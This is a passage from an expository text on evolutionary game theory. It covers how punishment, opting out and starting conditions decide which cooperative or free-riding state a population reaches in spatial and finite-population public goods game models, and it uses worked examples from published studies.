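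A border can also stall. *Bistable waves and propagation success on hexagonal lattice* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such borders, finds that in its model no border moves if the threshold is between one third and two thirds, and that outside this range borders move only in certain directions. If borders stall, both phases survive and the starting state still affects the outcome on a lattice of any size. In simulations, players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, which can free a stalled border, but only slowly.

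### Punishers and second-order free-riders in separate patches

In a well-mixed population, second-order free-riders mix with punishers and earn more. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, found that the two types separate on a lattice. Each then mainly borders on defectors, and the type that competes better against defectors takes over the sites that the other loses.

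The grid calculation suggests why punishers can win this contest. A punisher on a straight border pays 7γ more than a non-punishing contributor would there, and the defector opposite loses 7β to punishers across its five games. A punisher next to a lone defector pays only 2γ, while the defector loses 20β, because all four co-players in each of its five games are punishers. Punishing therefore strengthens a patch most against isolated defectors, even if a fine costs the punisher as much as it takes from the defector.

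Helbing and colleagues show a run with r = 4.4 in which the fine and the cost of punishing were both 0.025 per act. Defectors were the most common type after 10 steps and second-order free-riders after 100. By 500 steps, punishers and second-order free-riders had formed separate patches with defectors between them. By 2,000 steps, the second-order free-riders were gone and punishers were a large majority, with a few defectors left. Stopping the run at 100 steps would have put the wrong phase on the diagram.

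Punishers displace second-order free-riders faster while defectors are present. If heavy fines eliminate defectors early, punishers and second-order free-riders earn the same, and the border between their patches moves only by chance. Helbing and colleagues needed up to ten million steps on a 400 by 400 lattice to see punishers win in such cases.

### Letting prepared blocks compete

With three or more strategies, a random start can fail because a strategy dies out before the mix that needs it has formed. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool punishment*, describe a procedure that avoids this:

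1. List the candidate states, including mixes of two or three strategies that persist on their own.
2. Give each candidate a large block of the lattice and forbid copying across the borders.
3. Wait until every block has settled into its typical pattern.
4. Open the borders and see which state spreads.

A layout in which every pair of candidates shares a border tests them all in one run.

Their example has defectors, second-order free-riders and pool punishers, with r = 2. Pool punishers pay γ = 0.1 into a punishment fund in every game, and a defector pays a fine of β = 0.79 if her group contains at least one of them. In a group of pool punishers, a player who switched to defecting would save 0.7 but pay 0.79. If she kept contributing and only stopped paying into the fund, she would save 0.1 and pay no fine. Second-order free-riders therefore displace pool punishers. Defectors in turn displace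 second-order free-riders, and patches of pool punishers displace defectors.

Szolnoki and colleagues first ran this model from a random start on a 390 by 390 lattice. After 1,000 steps only pool punishers remained. The second-order free-riders must have died out before the defectors, because otherwise they would have displaced the pool punishers. From a prepared start with blocks of all three strategies, a lattice of the same size settled into a lasting cycle in which the strategies keep replacing one another. When they put this cycle next to a block of pool punishers, it spread and took over the block. With these parameter values, a random start gives a reliable result only on lattices larger than about 1,500 by 1,500, or 2.25 million players.

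Sometimes even that is far too small. At r = 3.5 and γ = 0.4, for fines between 0.607 and 0.660, the winning state is a cycle of three competitors, one of which is a mix of defectors and pool punishers. Random starts rarely produced this cycle, even on lattices larger than 5,000 by 5,000, because the second-order free-riders died out too soon. Starting with a 10 by 10 block of second-order free-riders was enough to produce it. In another part of the same diagram, the final state is either all defectors or all pool punishers, depending on which strategy by chance dies out first, so a lattice does not always give a unique outcome.

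The procedure can also locate a transition precisely. *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* includes players who can opt out of the game for a small, safe payoff. Some, called tolerant players, contribute only if their group has few enough defectors. At r = 2.80, a mix of defectors, contributors and players who always opt out displaced a four-strategy mix that included two tolerant types, but at r = 2.81 the four-strategy mix displaced the other. Each mix was stable on its own at both values, so separate runs could not have located the transition.

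At some parameter values in the same model, an alliance of two tolerant types that eliminates defectors never appeared from random starts on a 500 by 500 lattice but always won on a 6,000 by 6,000 lattice, which holds 36 million players. According to the paper, only the alliance's formation requires so many players. On a 200 by 200 lattice where it had failed to form, inserting a small patch of the missing type was enough for the alliance to take over. The large-lattice result is therefore relevant to a village if people can deliberately set up such a patch, for example by founding a club with its own rules. For a small population that starts from a random mix, the small lattice gives the better forecast.

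### Salahshour's diagram on a lattice

Salahshour repeated the analysis of the two punishment funds on a 200 by 200 lattice, where each player has eight neighbours and plays in nine groups of nine. The same four phases appeared, but the boundaries between them moved. Without effective punishment, plain contributors replaced plain defectors at r below 3, rather than about 9. Punishment mostly needed a higher multiplier m than in the well-mixed population, except near the boundary between plain defectors and plain contributors, where punishing contributors took over at a much lower m than elsewhere.

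The payoffs on a straight border explain why punishment became harder to establish. Suppose punishing contributors are on one side, plain contributors are on the other, and half of each fund goes to punishing those who did not pay into it (α = 0.5). Over nine games, a plain contributor saves 9 by not paying into the fund. She pays 3.75m in fines if she is in the row next to the border, but only 0.75m in the row behind it. The front row therefore earns less than the punishers once m exceeds 2.4, but the row behind earns more than them until m reaches 12, and front-row players mostly copy the row behind. Between these values the border hardly moves, and only when someone copies a neighbour who earns less.

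Such switches are equally common in both directions when m is about 3.8. In Salahshour's simulations at r = 4, the transition occurs slightly above 3.47, whereas in a well-mixed population with equal starting shares, punishing becomes worthwhile at about 2.2. The estimate of 3.8 leaves out the defectors who survive in narrow bands among plain contributors. These defectors weaken the plain contributors, which probably explains why the simulated value is lower and why punishment is easier to establish near the line where defectors are most common.

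The nearly stuck borders also match what Salahshour saw. One strategy quickly covered most of the lattice, and then rectangular blocks of another grew slowly along their straight sides. When two blocks met, the combined shape had inward corners, where players faced more punishers, and it quickly filled out into a rectangle again. A plot of the strategies' shares over time looked like a staircase.

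This slowness makes the exact position of the lines somewhat uncertain, because the runs behind the lattice diagram lasted only 1,000 steps. At m = 3.8, a player on a straight border switches about once in 450 steps, so slow blocks may still have been growing when the runs ended. Salahshour used longer runs, of 6,000 to 75,000 steps, to test whether the transitions were discontinuous. Every transition involving a punishing type gave a histogram of outcomes with two peaks, but each histogram came from only 10 or 20 runs on a 100 by 100 lattice. The transition between plain defectors and plain contributors looked continuous on an 800 by 800 lattice.

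Salahshour also reports that plain contributors survive at lower r than they would if the model had no punishing strategies, even where the punishers die out. Early on, punishing contributors remove defectors, which helps small blocks of plain contributors form. The difference in survival may be an effect of the random start. A straight border between plain contributors and defectors favours the contributors above r of about 2.25, so a large prepared block might have survived at r = 2.8 without punishers. The prepared-block procedure could settle this.

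### A recent check on the starting conditions

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, directly tested how much the starting conditions matter on a 1,200 by 1,200 lattice. Their model has defectors, second-order free-riders and two types of punisher. One type always imposes the same fine. The other doubles both the fine and its own cost in groups with a majority of contributors in Model 1, and in groups with a majority of defectors in Model 2. With r = 2.5 and γ = 0.4, Lee and colleagues raised the fine from 0.4 to 0.6 in steps of 0.01 and ran the model 30 times at each value.

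| Start | Transition in Model 1 | Transition in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Random, with rare mutations | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Blocks of 20 by 20 players | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The starting arrangement affected the transition in Model 2 but not in Model 1. Doubling fines among contributors rather than among defectors lowers the fine needed by about 15% with random starts and by about 10% with blocks, so the ranking of the two models is more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

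Lee and colleagues regard random starts with rare mutations as the most reliable method, partly because the results matched those from random starts without mutations. That match is weak evidence that the method is reliable for Model 2. At a mutation rate of one in a million, about 1.4 mutants appear on the lattice per step, nearly always far apart. At a fine of 0.52, a lone uniform punisher among defectors earns −10.5 in total while her neighbours earn about zero, so nobody copies her. Such mutations bring back lost strategies one player at a time, but they cannot create the patch that punishers need to spread.

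The block runs do not show whether the transition is at 0.51 or 0.54 either, because the blocks were small and Lee and colleagues did not let mixed states form before opening the borders. They also ran Model 2 from four wide stripes on a smaller lattice at a fine of 0.50. Defectors took over, which is consistent with either value. Running large blocks at a fine of 0.52, and letting mixed states form before opening the borders, would distinguish the two values, because punishers should win there only if the transition is at 0.51.

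## Working out which stable state the population reaches

On a large lattice, competition between patches often determines which of several stable states a population reaches. In a well-mixed population, the outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies and, over much longer periods, on chance.

### Measuring a basin of attraction

To estimate a basin's size, a modeller runs the model from many random starting mixes and counts the share of runs that end in each stable state. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) describes the procedure and its pitfalls. The accuracy depends on the number of runs, not the number of strategies. If a share p of n runs reaches a state, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), a formula that *Basins with tentacles* (2021) applies to rings of coupled oscillators. With 1,000 runs and a basin that holds 57% of the starts, the error is about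 1.6 percentage points. Small basins are easy to miss. A basin that holds one start in a thousand has a 37% chance of being missed in 1,000 runs.

Starts near a boundary are also hard to classify, because the population leaves the threshold very slowly and a short run may end before its direction is clear. If a modeller knows the starting share of punishers only to within one percentage point, the outcome is uncertain for every start within a point of the threshold, which is 2% of the line. Doubling the precision halves that fraction. Where basins interleave in a fractal pattern, as the 2016 paper warns, even a large gain in precision removes little of the uncertainty.

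The measured share also depends on how the modeller draws the starts. In the game between punishers and defectors with N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.2 and a fine of 0.5, the threshold is 3/7, or 43% punishers. Four ways of drawing the start give very different answers:

| How the modeller draws the starting mix | Runs that end with everyone punishing |
|---|---|
| All shares of punishers from 0 to 100% equally likely | 57% |
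| Each of 100 players tosses a fair coin | 93% |
| Each of 1,000 players tosses a fair coin | More than 99.999% |
| Each of 100 players punishes with a probability of 30% | Less than 1% |

Coin tosses nearly always produce a mix close to half and half, which lies inside the punishers' basin. Only the first row measures the length of the basin. *Basins of Attraction for Chimera States* (2015) makes the same point about two groups of oscillators. It draws each group's degree of synchrony evenly between 0 and 1, but a large group whose members start at random is hardly ever synchronised, so the measured shares do not give such a group's odds of reaching each state. In *The Size of the Sync Basin Revisited* (2017), a property of the starting state correlated at 0.47 with the same property of the final state. Counts of outcomes from too few random starts may therefore partly reflect how the modeller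 drew those starts.

Drawing all mixes with equal probability is not neutral either. With two strategies, punishers make up more than 43% of the population in 57% of draws. That falls to 33% with three strategies and 19% with four, because the population is divided among more types. A modeller can therefore shrink the measured basin of enforced cooperation by adding a strategy that hardly anyone would use, even if nothing about the existing players changes.

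Some questions call for starting points close to an existing state, such as how large a shock a community that already enforces a norm can absorb. In the example, it can absorb any shock that leaves at least 43% punishers. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) uses a general version of this measure, the fraction of points within a given distance of a state that belong to its basin. This fraction can mislead when a model has very many variables. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) proves for rings of oscillators that sampling near a stable state misses the bulk of its basin. A replicator equation for two to four strategies has too few variables for this to matter much, but a lattice model has one variable for every site.

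### Two starts that differ by one player in ten thousand

*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) compares two initial states on opposite sides of a boundary. Groups of five play with r = 3 and c = 1, and anyone may stay out for a safe payoff of 1. Punishers pay 0.1 into a fund before the game. Each payment reduces the payoff of every defector and second-order free-rider in the group by 0.16.

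Both runs begin with 25% second-order free-riders and 25% defectors. In one run, 25.97% are punishers and 24.03% are non-participants. The punishers gradually die out, and the other three types keep replacing one another in a cycle. In the other run, 25.98% are punishers and 24.02% are non-participants. The second-order free-riders die out first, then the non-participants and the defectors, leaving only punishers.

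Every bistable model has such pairs of starting points. In the two-strategy game, a formula gives the threshold, and the population moves toward its final state from the start. But in the game with non-participants, the two populations oscillate in much the same way before they diverge, so their early behaviour can't be used to predict which state each will reach.

### How the learning rule moves the boundary

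With two strategies, the boundary stays at the mix where average payoffs are equal, as long as players tend to adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff. Switching between such learning rules changes only how fast the population moves. With three strategies, the population's mix moves within a triangle, and its direction depends on how fast each strategy shrinks compared with the others.

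This explains why, in the model with opportunists that Hauert and colleagues studied, the all-punisher state has a smaller basin under best reply than under proportional copying. For example, with their payoffs (N = 5, r = 1.5, c = 4, γ = 1, β = 2) and an opportunism of 0.2, a population might start with 50% punishers, 15% defectors and 35% second-order free-riders. The second-order free-riders then earn the most. Punishers earn 0.5 less than second-order free-riders, and defectors earn 1.2 less than them.

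Under proportional copying, the defectors' share falls at a rate of 80% per unit of time and the punishers' at only 6%. In a numerical solution of the equations, the punishers' share never drops below 48%. Once defectors are below about 3%, punishers spend little on fining, so the opportunists' contributions give them the advantage and they take over.

Under best-reply dynamics, everyone who reconsiders their strategy becomes a second-order free-rider, so punishers and defectors shrink by the same percentage. When defectors have fallen from 15% to 10%, punishers have fallen from 50% to 34%. Defecting then becomes the best reply, and the population ends in general free-riding.

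Even starting states that lead to cooperation take a different path under best reply, or when players copy any better-paid player. The population reaches a line of states on which punishers and second-order free-riders earn the same payoff, and stays there until random shocks push it along to the all-punisher state.

### Crossing between states by chance

In an infinitely large population, a stable state lasts until something from outside disturbs it, but in a finite population the players' own random choices eventually carry the population out of any basin. Foster and Young (1990) defined stability for systems under constant random disturbance and showed that it differs from ordinary stability. A state is stochastically stable if, in the long run, the population spends a substantial part of its time there even as the disturbances become extremely rare.

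Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population that moves towards the currently more successful strategy while mutations keep occurring. They found that ongoing mutation drastically reduces the set of outcomes that survive in the long run. If players never copy anyone who earns less, the population can leave a stable state only when enough players mutate at about the same time. With 100 players and a threshold of 43% punishers, 43 defectors would have to mutate into punishers to end general free-riding, while 58 punishers would have to mutate into defectors to end enforced cooperation. When mutations are very rare, 43 simultaneous mutations are vastly more likely than 58, so the population spends nearly all its time in the punishing state.

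Players in most simulations also copy worse-paid players now and then, which makes crossings much easier. Sigmund and colleagues use a common rule of this kind. A player with payoff P compares herself with someone who earns P′ and copies that person with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−s(P′ − P)]).

Here s is the copying strength. At s = 0, a player copies another with a probability of 50%, whatever their payoffs. At very large s, players always copy someone with a higher payoff and never someone with a lower one. At s = 1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more with a probability of 73% and someone who earns 1 less with a probability of 27%.

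Suppose a single punisher appears among M − 1 defectors. Each time the number of punishers changes, it goes up or down by one. With l punishers present, a step down is exp(s[P_D − P_P]) times as likely as a step up, where P_D and P_P are the two types' average payoffs at that moment. From the theory of such processes, the probability that punishers take over the whole population is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_q exp(s Σ_l [P_D − P_P])).

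The inner sum, over l from 1 to q, adds up the payoff disadvantages that punishers have to overcome to grow in number from one to q. The outer sum runs over q from 1 to M − 1. The inner sum is largest when q is at the threshold, and this value dominates the result.

In a large population, the calculation reduces to the area of a triangle. In the example, A = 2.8 and B = 1.2, so the punishers' disadvantage, B − Ax, falls from 1.2 at x = 0 to zero at x = 3/7. The triangle's area is B²/(2A) = 0.257, so at s = 1 the chance that one punisher takes over is roughly exp(−0.257M). For one defector among punishers, the triangle spans x = 3/7 to x = 1 and its area is (A − B)²/(2A) = 0.457, so the chance is roughly exp(−0.457M). At M = 100, that is about 7 in a trillion for the punisher and 1 in 70 billion billion for the defector.

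These estimates leave out all the terms of the sum except the largest. The full formula gives lower odds:

| Population | Lone punisher takes over | Lone defector takes over | Long-run time spent punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 14,000 | 88% |
| 50 | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 20 billion | 99.97% |
| 100 | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 240 billion billion | Almost 100% |

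In the last column, the odds of finding everyone punishing rather than everyone defecting are exp(0.2M − 2), so the two states are equally likely at 10 players. The −2 arises because, in a small population, a contributor meets slightly fewer other contributors than a defector does.

The last column is a poor forecast for any real population of 100 because the population would take too long to get there. Suppose each player reconsiders once a day and one reconsideration in 10,000 is a random switch. If everyone starts by defecting, punishers would take over a population of 20 after about 2,600 years on average, a population of 50 after nearly four million years, and a population of 100 after about a trillion years. The starting basin therefore determines the outcome in a population of 100 for any period that matters, even though punishment is the stochastically stable state.

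The wait depends heavily on how closely people attend to payoffs. If the copying strength is 0.1 instead of 1, a lone punisher in a population of 100 takes over about once in 640 attempts, the average wait falls to about 180 years, and punishment is the norm 86% of the time.

The calculation treats one newcomer at a time, so random switches (mutations) must be rare enough for each newcomer's strategy to die out or take over before the next one appears. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) gives a rule of thumb for weak selection, where payoffs hardly influence copying. The mutation rate should be below 1/M² for a population of size M, or 1 in 10,000 for a population of 100. According to the paper, this argument does not extend to stronger selection. For example, when two strategies have a stable mix, selection can keep a population mixed for a very long time.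 In the bistable example, selection removes newcomers quickly, which makes the approximation safer.

### Different kinds of chance can favour different states

When the payoff difference is linear in x, the state with the larger basin is stochastically stable, whether the population leaves a state through many simultaneous mutations or through one newcomer whose strategy spreads through a run of unlikely copying. A threshold below one half therefore favours punishers. The same rule predicts which way a border between patches moves.

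The agreement disappears when the payoff difference is curved. In the example from *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, where the multiplication factor rises from 1.1 to R if all five group members contribute, the payoff difference is (R − 1.1)x⁴ − 0.78. Three ways of choosing between full contribution and general free-riding give three different requirements:

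| How the population changes state | Full contribution wins if R exceeds |
|---|---|
| One newcomer and chance copying | 5.0 |
| An advancing border between large patches | 6.6 |
| Many simultaneous mutations | 13.6 |

For 100 players, the sum in the takeover formula raises the first value to the paper's 5.2. The three values differ because each process depends differently on the payoff difference. The outcome of chance copying depends on the sum of the payoff difference over all mixes, while the movement of a border depends more on the difference at mixes near one half. If players leave a state only by simultaneous mutation, the outcome depends only on whether the threshold is above or below one half. At R = 6 the threshold is 63% contributors, so a population that needs simultaneous mutations to change state would mostly free-ride, while one in which players sometimes copy worse-paid neighbours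 would mostly contribute.

Enforcers can be stable and still be rare in the long run. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes a game between selfish agents and enforcers who send a share h of their output to humans. If u is the share of selfish agents in the population, their fitness is u and the enforcers' is (1 − h)(1 − u). A lone selfish agent among enforcers has low fitness, so enforcement is stable. But enforcers have the higher fitness only when they make up more than 1/(2 − h) of the population, which is above one half for any positive h and 56% at h = 0.2. The paper proves that their long-run weight vanishes under persistent mutation, even if mutation is equally likely in both directions.

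### A third strategy reverses the result

The two-strategy calculation assumes that enforced cooperation can end only if defectors invade despite heavy fines. It can end much more easily through second-order free-riders, because they earn the same as punishers while nobody defects. A single second-order free-rider takes over a population of punishers by chance with probability 1/M, and defectors then face no fines.

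In a population of M = 20 with the same payoffs, a lone punisher among defectors takes over once in 1,900 attempts, a second-order free-rider among punishers once in 20, and a defector among second-order free-riders in 41% of attempts. With these probabilities, the population spends about 99% of its time in general free-riding and about 1% in enforced cooperation. Without second-order free-riders, it would consist of punishers 88% of the time. This reversal is more extreme in larger populations, because the chance of leaving enforced cooperation falls only as 1/M while the chance of reaching it falls exponentially.

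Chance can also favour second-order free-riders without bringing defectors back. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated a finite population with a punishment fund that fined second-order free-riders too little to stop them from beating punishers. Without mutation, these free-riders could take over even very large populations, provided they started rare. Punishers probably had time to remove the last defector before the free-riders became common, so nobody was left to exploit the free-riders. Any mutation would bring defectors back.

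### Letting people opt out

Sigmund and colleagues showed that a population can escape general free-riding without heavier fines if players may stay out of the game and earn a fixed payoff σ. The paper's examples use groups of five, r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1 and a population of 100. A peer punisher pays 0.7 to impose a fine of 0.7. A pool punisher pays 0.7 into the fund, and each such payment reduces an offender's payoff by 0.7. Contributions benefit only the other four group members, so each player earns 0 if everyone free-rides and 2 if everyone contributes. If only one person wants to play, the game does not take place and that person also earns σ.

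Without punishment, the three types replace one another in a cycle. Defectors spread among contributors. Non-participants then spread among defectors, because they earn 1 while defectors earn 0. Among non-participants, a single contributor finds no partner and earns 1 like everyone else. If a second contributor appears by chance, the two can play together, earn 2 and spread. The cycle does not end in lasting cooperation, but it repeatedly returns the population to a state where contributors, and punishers too, can start to spread from one or two players.

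To find the long-run shares, Sigmund and colleagues take the limit of very rare mutation and very strong copying. The population is then almost always uniform, and each newcomer takes over with certainty, by luck or not at all. The authors list the transitions between uniform states and compute how much time the population spends in each:

| Punishment available | Second-order free-riders | Defectors | Non-participants | Pool punishers | Peer punishers |
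|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – |
| Pool, fining defectors only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | – |
| Pool, also fining second-order free-riders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Peer | 2% | 2% | 2% | – | 94% |
| Both, fining defectors only | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Both, also fining second-order free-riders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

(In the first row, "second-order free-riders" are simply contributors, since there is no punishment to leave to others.)

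Peer punishers do well because they are hard to replace. Defectors die out among them, and non-participants earn less than they do. Second-order free-riders can replace them only by drift, which succeeds once in 100 attempts. Among the other types, a suitable newcomer takes over either every time or half the time. As the population size M grows, drift takes even longer, and the peer punishers' share, (M + 2)/(M + 8), approaches 100%.

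Pool punishers lose this protection unless they also fine second-order free-riders, who contribute but do not pay for punishment. Pool punishers pay 0.7 even when nobody offends, so without this fine a second-order free-rider earns more and this strategy takes over. With the fine, a lone second-order free-rider saves 0.7 but loses 2.8, and no newcomer can displace the pool punishers.

In the limit of very rare mutation, allowing peer punishers to fine second-order free-riders makes no difference. A peer punisher can spot a second-order free-rider only when that person fails to punish a defector, and the three types almost never meet. Which of the two systems prevails therefore depends on whether the fund fines everyone who has not paid into it. Players earn less under the more stable system: each earns 1.3 under pool punishment, 2 under peer punishment and 1 by staying out.

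If nobody may opt out, defectors take over under peer punishment, where drift undermines the punishers, and also under pool punishment that spares second-order free-riders. Simulations of pool punishment with second-order fines ended with defectors as well, although an established population of pool punishers resists them. Pool punishers must make up more than 1.7/2.8, or 61%, of the population to do better than defectors, so the one-half rule favours defectors. If each payment funded a fine above 0.85 instead of 0.7, the threshold would fall below one half and punishers would have the long-run advantage. Whether defectors win the compulsory game when the fund fines second-order free-riders therefore depends on the size of the fine.

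Frequent mutation destabilizes peer punishment most. At mutation rates around 0.01, second-order free-riders and defectors appear too often for punishers to remain common, and most players opt out of the game. Pool punishment with second-order fines remains stable at much higher rates.

### Fines from an institution that already exists

*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) proves a stronger result for an institution that nobody has to set up. Every participant pays an entrance fee of σ, so second-order free-riding cannot arise. Non-participants earn nothing. In a group of m participants, the institution spends mδ on fines, which the group's defectors share.

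If participation is compulsory, the game is bistable for δ between c/N and c. With N = 5 and c = 1, that range runs from 0.2 to 1. The threshold share of contributors solves

δ(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴) = 1.

At δ = 0.25 the threshold share of contributors is 89%, so almost any mixed start ends in general free-riding. Chance would not help contributors much either, because the payoff difference summed over all mixes, as in the takeover formula, favours them only if δ is above 0.44.

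If people may stay out, contributors take over from any starting state for every δ above 0.2, provided there are occasional small random shocks. Defectors pay the fee and receive nothing, so they do worse than people who stay out, and soon almost nobody takes part. With so few participants, a handful of individuals can change the mix, so by chance nearly all those who remain may be contributors. They then earn r − 1 − σ, which is 1.5 with Sasaki's values of r = 3 and σ = 0.5, and others copy them. Once everyone has joined, a lone defector would save 1 but pay the whole fine of 5δ, which is 1.25 when δ = 0.25.

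Sasaki contrasts this with models in which random fluctuations select the state with the larger basin. With optional participation, the population reaches cooperation even if cooperation's basin in the compulsory game is tiny, because the population does not have to cross the threshold within that game. Players stop participating, and when they rejoin, the population is on the cooperative side of the threshold.

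The option to leave the game does not help when the institution pays rewards instead of imposing fines. With rewards, compulsory participation leads to a stable mix of contributors and defectors from any starting state. With the same payoffs and δ between 0.2 and about 0.28, the option to leave destroys that mix, and everyone ends up outside the game.

### Why very large populations are different

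Sasaki's institution has a guaranteed income. If punishers must fund the institution themselves, being able to opt out is not enough for rare punishers to spread in a very large population. Sasaki and colleagues show this with the replicator equation for the game described earlier, in which two nearly identical starting points led to different outcomes. When punishers are very rare, the shares of contributors, defectors and non-participants cycle endlessly. Averaged over a full cycle, punishers earn less than the others by exactly what they pay into the fund, so they die out, even though a population of only punishers is stable.

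This does not contradict Sigmund and colleagues, whose punishers start in a small population where everyone has left the game. A lone punisher there has no partners, so it loses nothing by being a punisher and needs only one lucky step to start spreading. An infinitely large population with a permanent cycle never becomes uniform in this way. The escape by opting out therefore requires a population small enough, and mutation rare enough, for everyone to be out of the game at the same time.

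Sasaki and colleagues propose a different way for rare punishers to take over. Some contributors pay 1 into a reward fund, which doubles the money and shares it among those who contribute to the public good. Punishers receive a double share. In one run, punishers and rewarders each start at one player in 10,000. Rewarders spread first and replace the non-participants, although second-order free-riders exploit them. The rewards then cover the rare punishers' costs, so punishers spread too. Once punishers dominate, rewarders earn less than punishers and disappear. This also works when nobody can opt out, as with public goods such as a stable climate.

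### Punishers who act only when it helps

In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) question another part of these models, the list of strategies. They extend the model of Sigmund and colleagues by letting players fund an antisocial institution that fines contributors. When players cannot see which institutions exist, antisocial punishers never become common for long, but they help to replace contributors. In simulations with 50 players, cooperation fell by about 6%.

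The result changes when players can see the institutions before they decide. Some then become opportunists, who contribute only if a prosocial institution is in place. While everyone free-rides, opportunists behave exactly like defectors and earn the same, so their share can drift upwards. If a single player then pays 0.7 to set up the institution, the four opportunists in her group all contribute, so she earns 1.3 and they earn 2 each. Players in groups without an institution earn nothing. While institution-builders are rare, nearly all opportunists are in such groups, so institution-builders earn more on average and spread.

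They do not take over completely, because once an institution exists an opportunist in the same group saves the 0.7. The two types balance when the share of opportunists is

x = (γ/[rc − c])^(1/(N − 1)),

which is 77% with r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.7 and N = 5. The remaining 23% are enough to establish an institution in 73% of groups. This mix resists all other single newcomers, and it forms with or without the option to stay out. Non-participation only makes the route from defection to cooperation faster.

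Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) reach a similar conclusion for peer punishment in *Coordinated punishment of defectors sustains cooperation and can proliferate when rare*. In their model, punishers signal that they are willing to punish, and do so only if enough others signal too. The total cost of punishing a free-rider falls as more punishers take part. Unlike punishers who act alone, punishers who coordinate in this way can spread when rare, and average payoffs rise when they do.

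In a small example, coordination removes most of the barrier. Groups of five play ten rounds with r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.2 and a fine of 0.3. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4 net, so one punisher's fine cannot make defectors contribute, but two punishers' fines can. A lone punisher who always contributes and punishes loses 1.2 in every round. If punishers instead give up 0.01 to send a signal, and behave like defectors unless they see a second signal, a lone signaller loses only 0.01.

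If two signallers meet, both contribute and fine the three defectors in the first round, which leaves each signaller with −0.4. The defectors then contribute for the remaining nine rounds, and everyone earns 2 per round. Each signaller ends with 17.6, before subtracting the signal's cost of 0.01, while defectors in ordinary groups earn nothing. If signallers are a small fraction x of the population, a signaller meets another with a probability of about 4x, so signallers earn more than defectors when 4x × 17.6 exceeds 0.01. The threshold is about one player in 7,000. With the same fine, the threshold for punishers who act unconditionally in a single round is 60%.

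Coordination lowers the threshold in this example but does not quite remove it, because the first signaller has nobody to coordinate with. Any tendency for signallers to end up in the same group, for instance because they are friends or relatives, would remove the rest of the threshold. As signallers become common, most groups contain more punishers than they need, and a player who leaves the punishing to others does slightly better. The population then settles into a mix of punishers and second-order free-riders, much like the mix of institution-builders and opportunists.

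## Predicting the social norm of a real population

A model's stable state is a mix of strategies. To match it to a norm in a real community, an observer has to find out whether most people contribute and what happens to someone who does the opposite of the majority. The four strategies in Salahshour's model of two punishment funds cover the possible answers.

| Dominant strategy | Do most people contribute? | Who pays fines? | Description |
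|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defectors | No | Nobody | No norm |
| Plain contributors | Yes | Nobody | Unenforced contribution |
| Punishing contributors | Yes | Mainly those who withhold | Enforced contribution |
| Punishing defectors | No | Mainly those who contribute | Enforced non-contribution |

If a social norm is a behaviour that most people follow and that sanctions uphold, only the last two rows describe norms, and unenforced contribution is closer to a habit.

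Researchers cannot tell from contribution rates alone whether contribution is enforced, because peer punishers have nobody to fine while everyone contributes. A minority of enforcers can also sustain the norm. In García and Traulsen's model, 23% of the players set up the institutions that keep the other 77% contributing.

### What a multistable model can forecast

With r = 6, m = 5 and α = 0.5, three of the four rows are stable in Salahshour's model, so the payoffs rule out only unenforced contribution. Such a model can predict only that a population will end in a given basin's stable state if its current mix of strategies lies in that basin and the payoffs stay the same.

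In the five-player game between punishers and defectors with a fine of 0.5, punishers spread if they start above a threshold of 43% of the population. If a survey puts their share at 80%, give or take five points, it is safe to predict that they will spread. If it puts their share at 45% with the same margin, the true share could be on either side of the threshold, so the survey cannot be used to predict which way the population will go.

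The direction of recent change can show which norm a population is heading towards. With two strategies and constant payoffs, a rising share of punishers means that the population is above the threshold, even if nobody knows where the threshold is. But this signal is weak near the threshold, where it is most needed. At 45% punishers, their share grows by 1.5 percentage points per unit of time, compared with 17 points at 80%, so ordinary noise can easily hide the growth.

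With more strategies, the direction in which a population is moving can be a poor guide to where it will end up. In the game with non-participants, two populations moved almost identically before ending in different states. Predicting the outcome then requires knowing the share of every strategy.

People's behaviour may also change the payoffs. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, model people who help others according to their reputation. Discriminators help those in good standing, and defectors help nobody. A number n describes the common resource, from 0 (scarce) to 1 (abundant). If n is fixed above one half, both strategies are stable, and discriminators take over only if their starting share exceeds a threshold. When the benefit of helping is twice the cost, their formula gives a threshold of 53% at n = 1 and 27% at n = 0.75. If n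 is fixed below one half, discriminators spread from any starting share.

If defection depletes the resource, a population of defectors eventually reaches resource levels at which discriminators can invade. Jiang and colleagues found that this feedback can remove the bistability and lead to cooperation whatever the starting mix. A model with fixed payoffs would predict permanent defection from some of the same starting mixes. This result assumes that scarcity makes helping individually profitable. If scarcity instead made individuals compete for whatever is left, the feedback would make the collapse worse.

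### Choosing the starting mix

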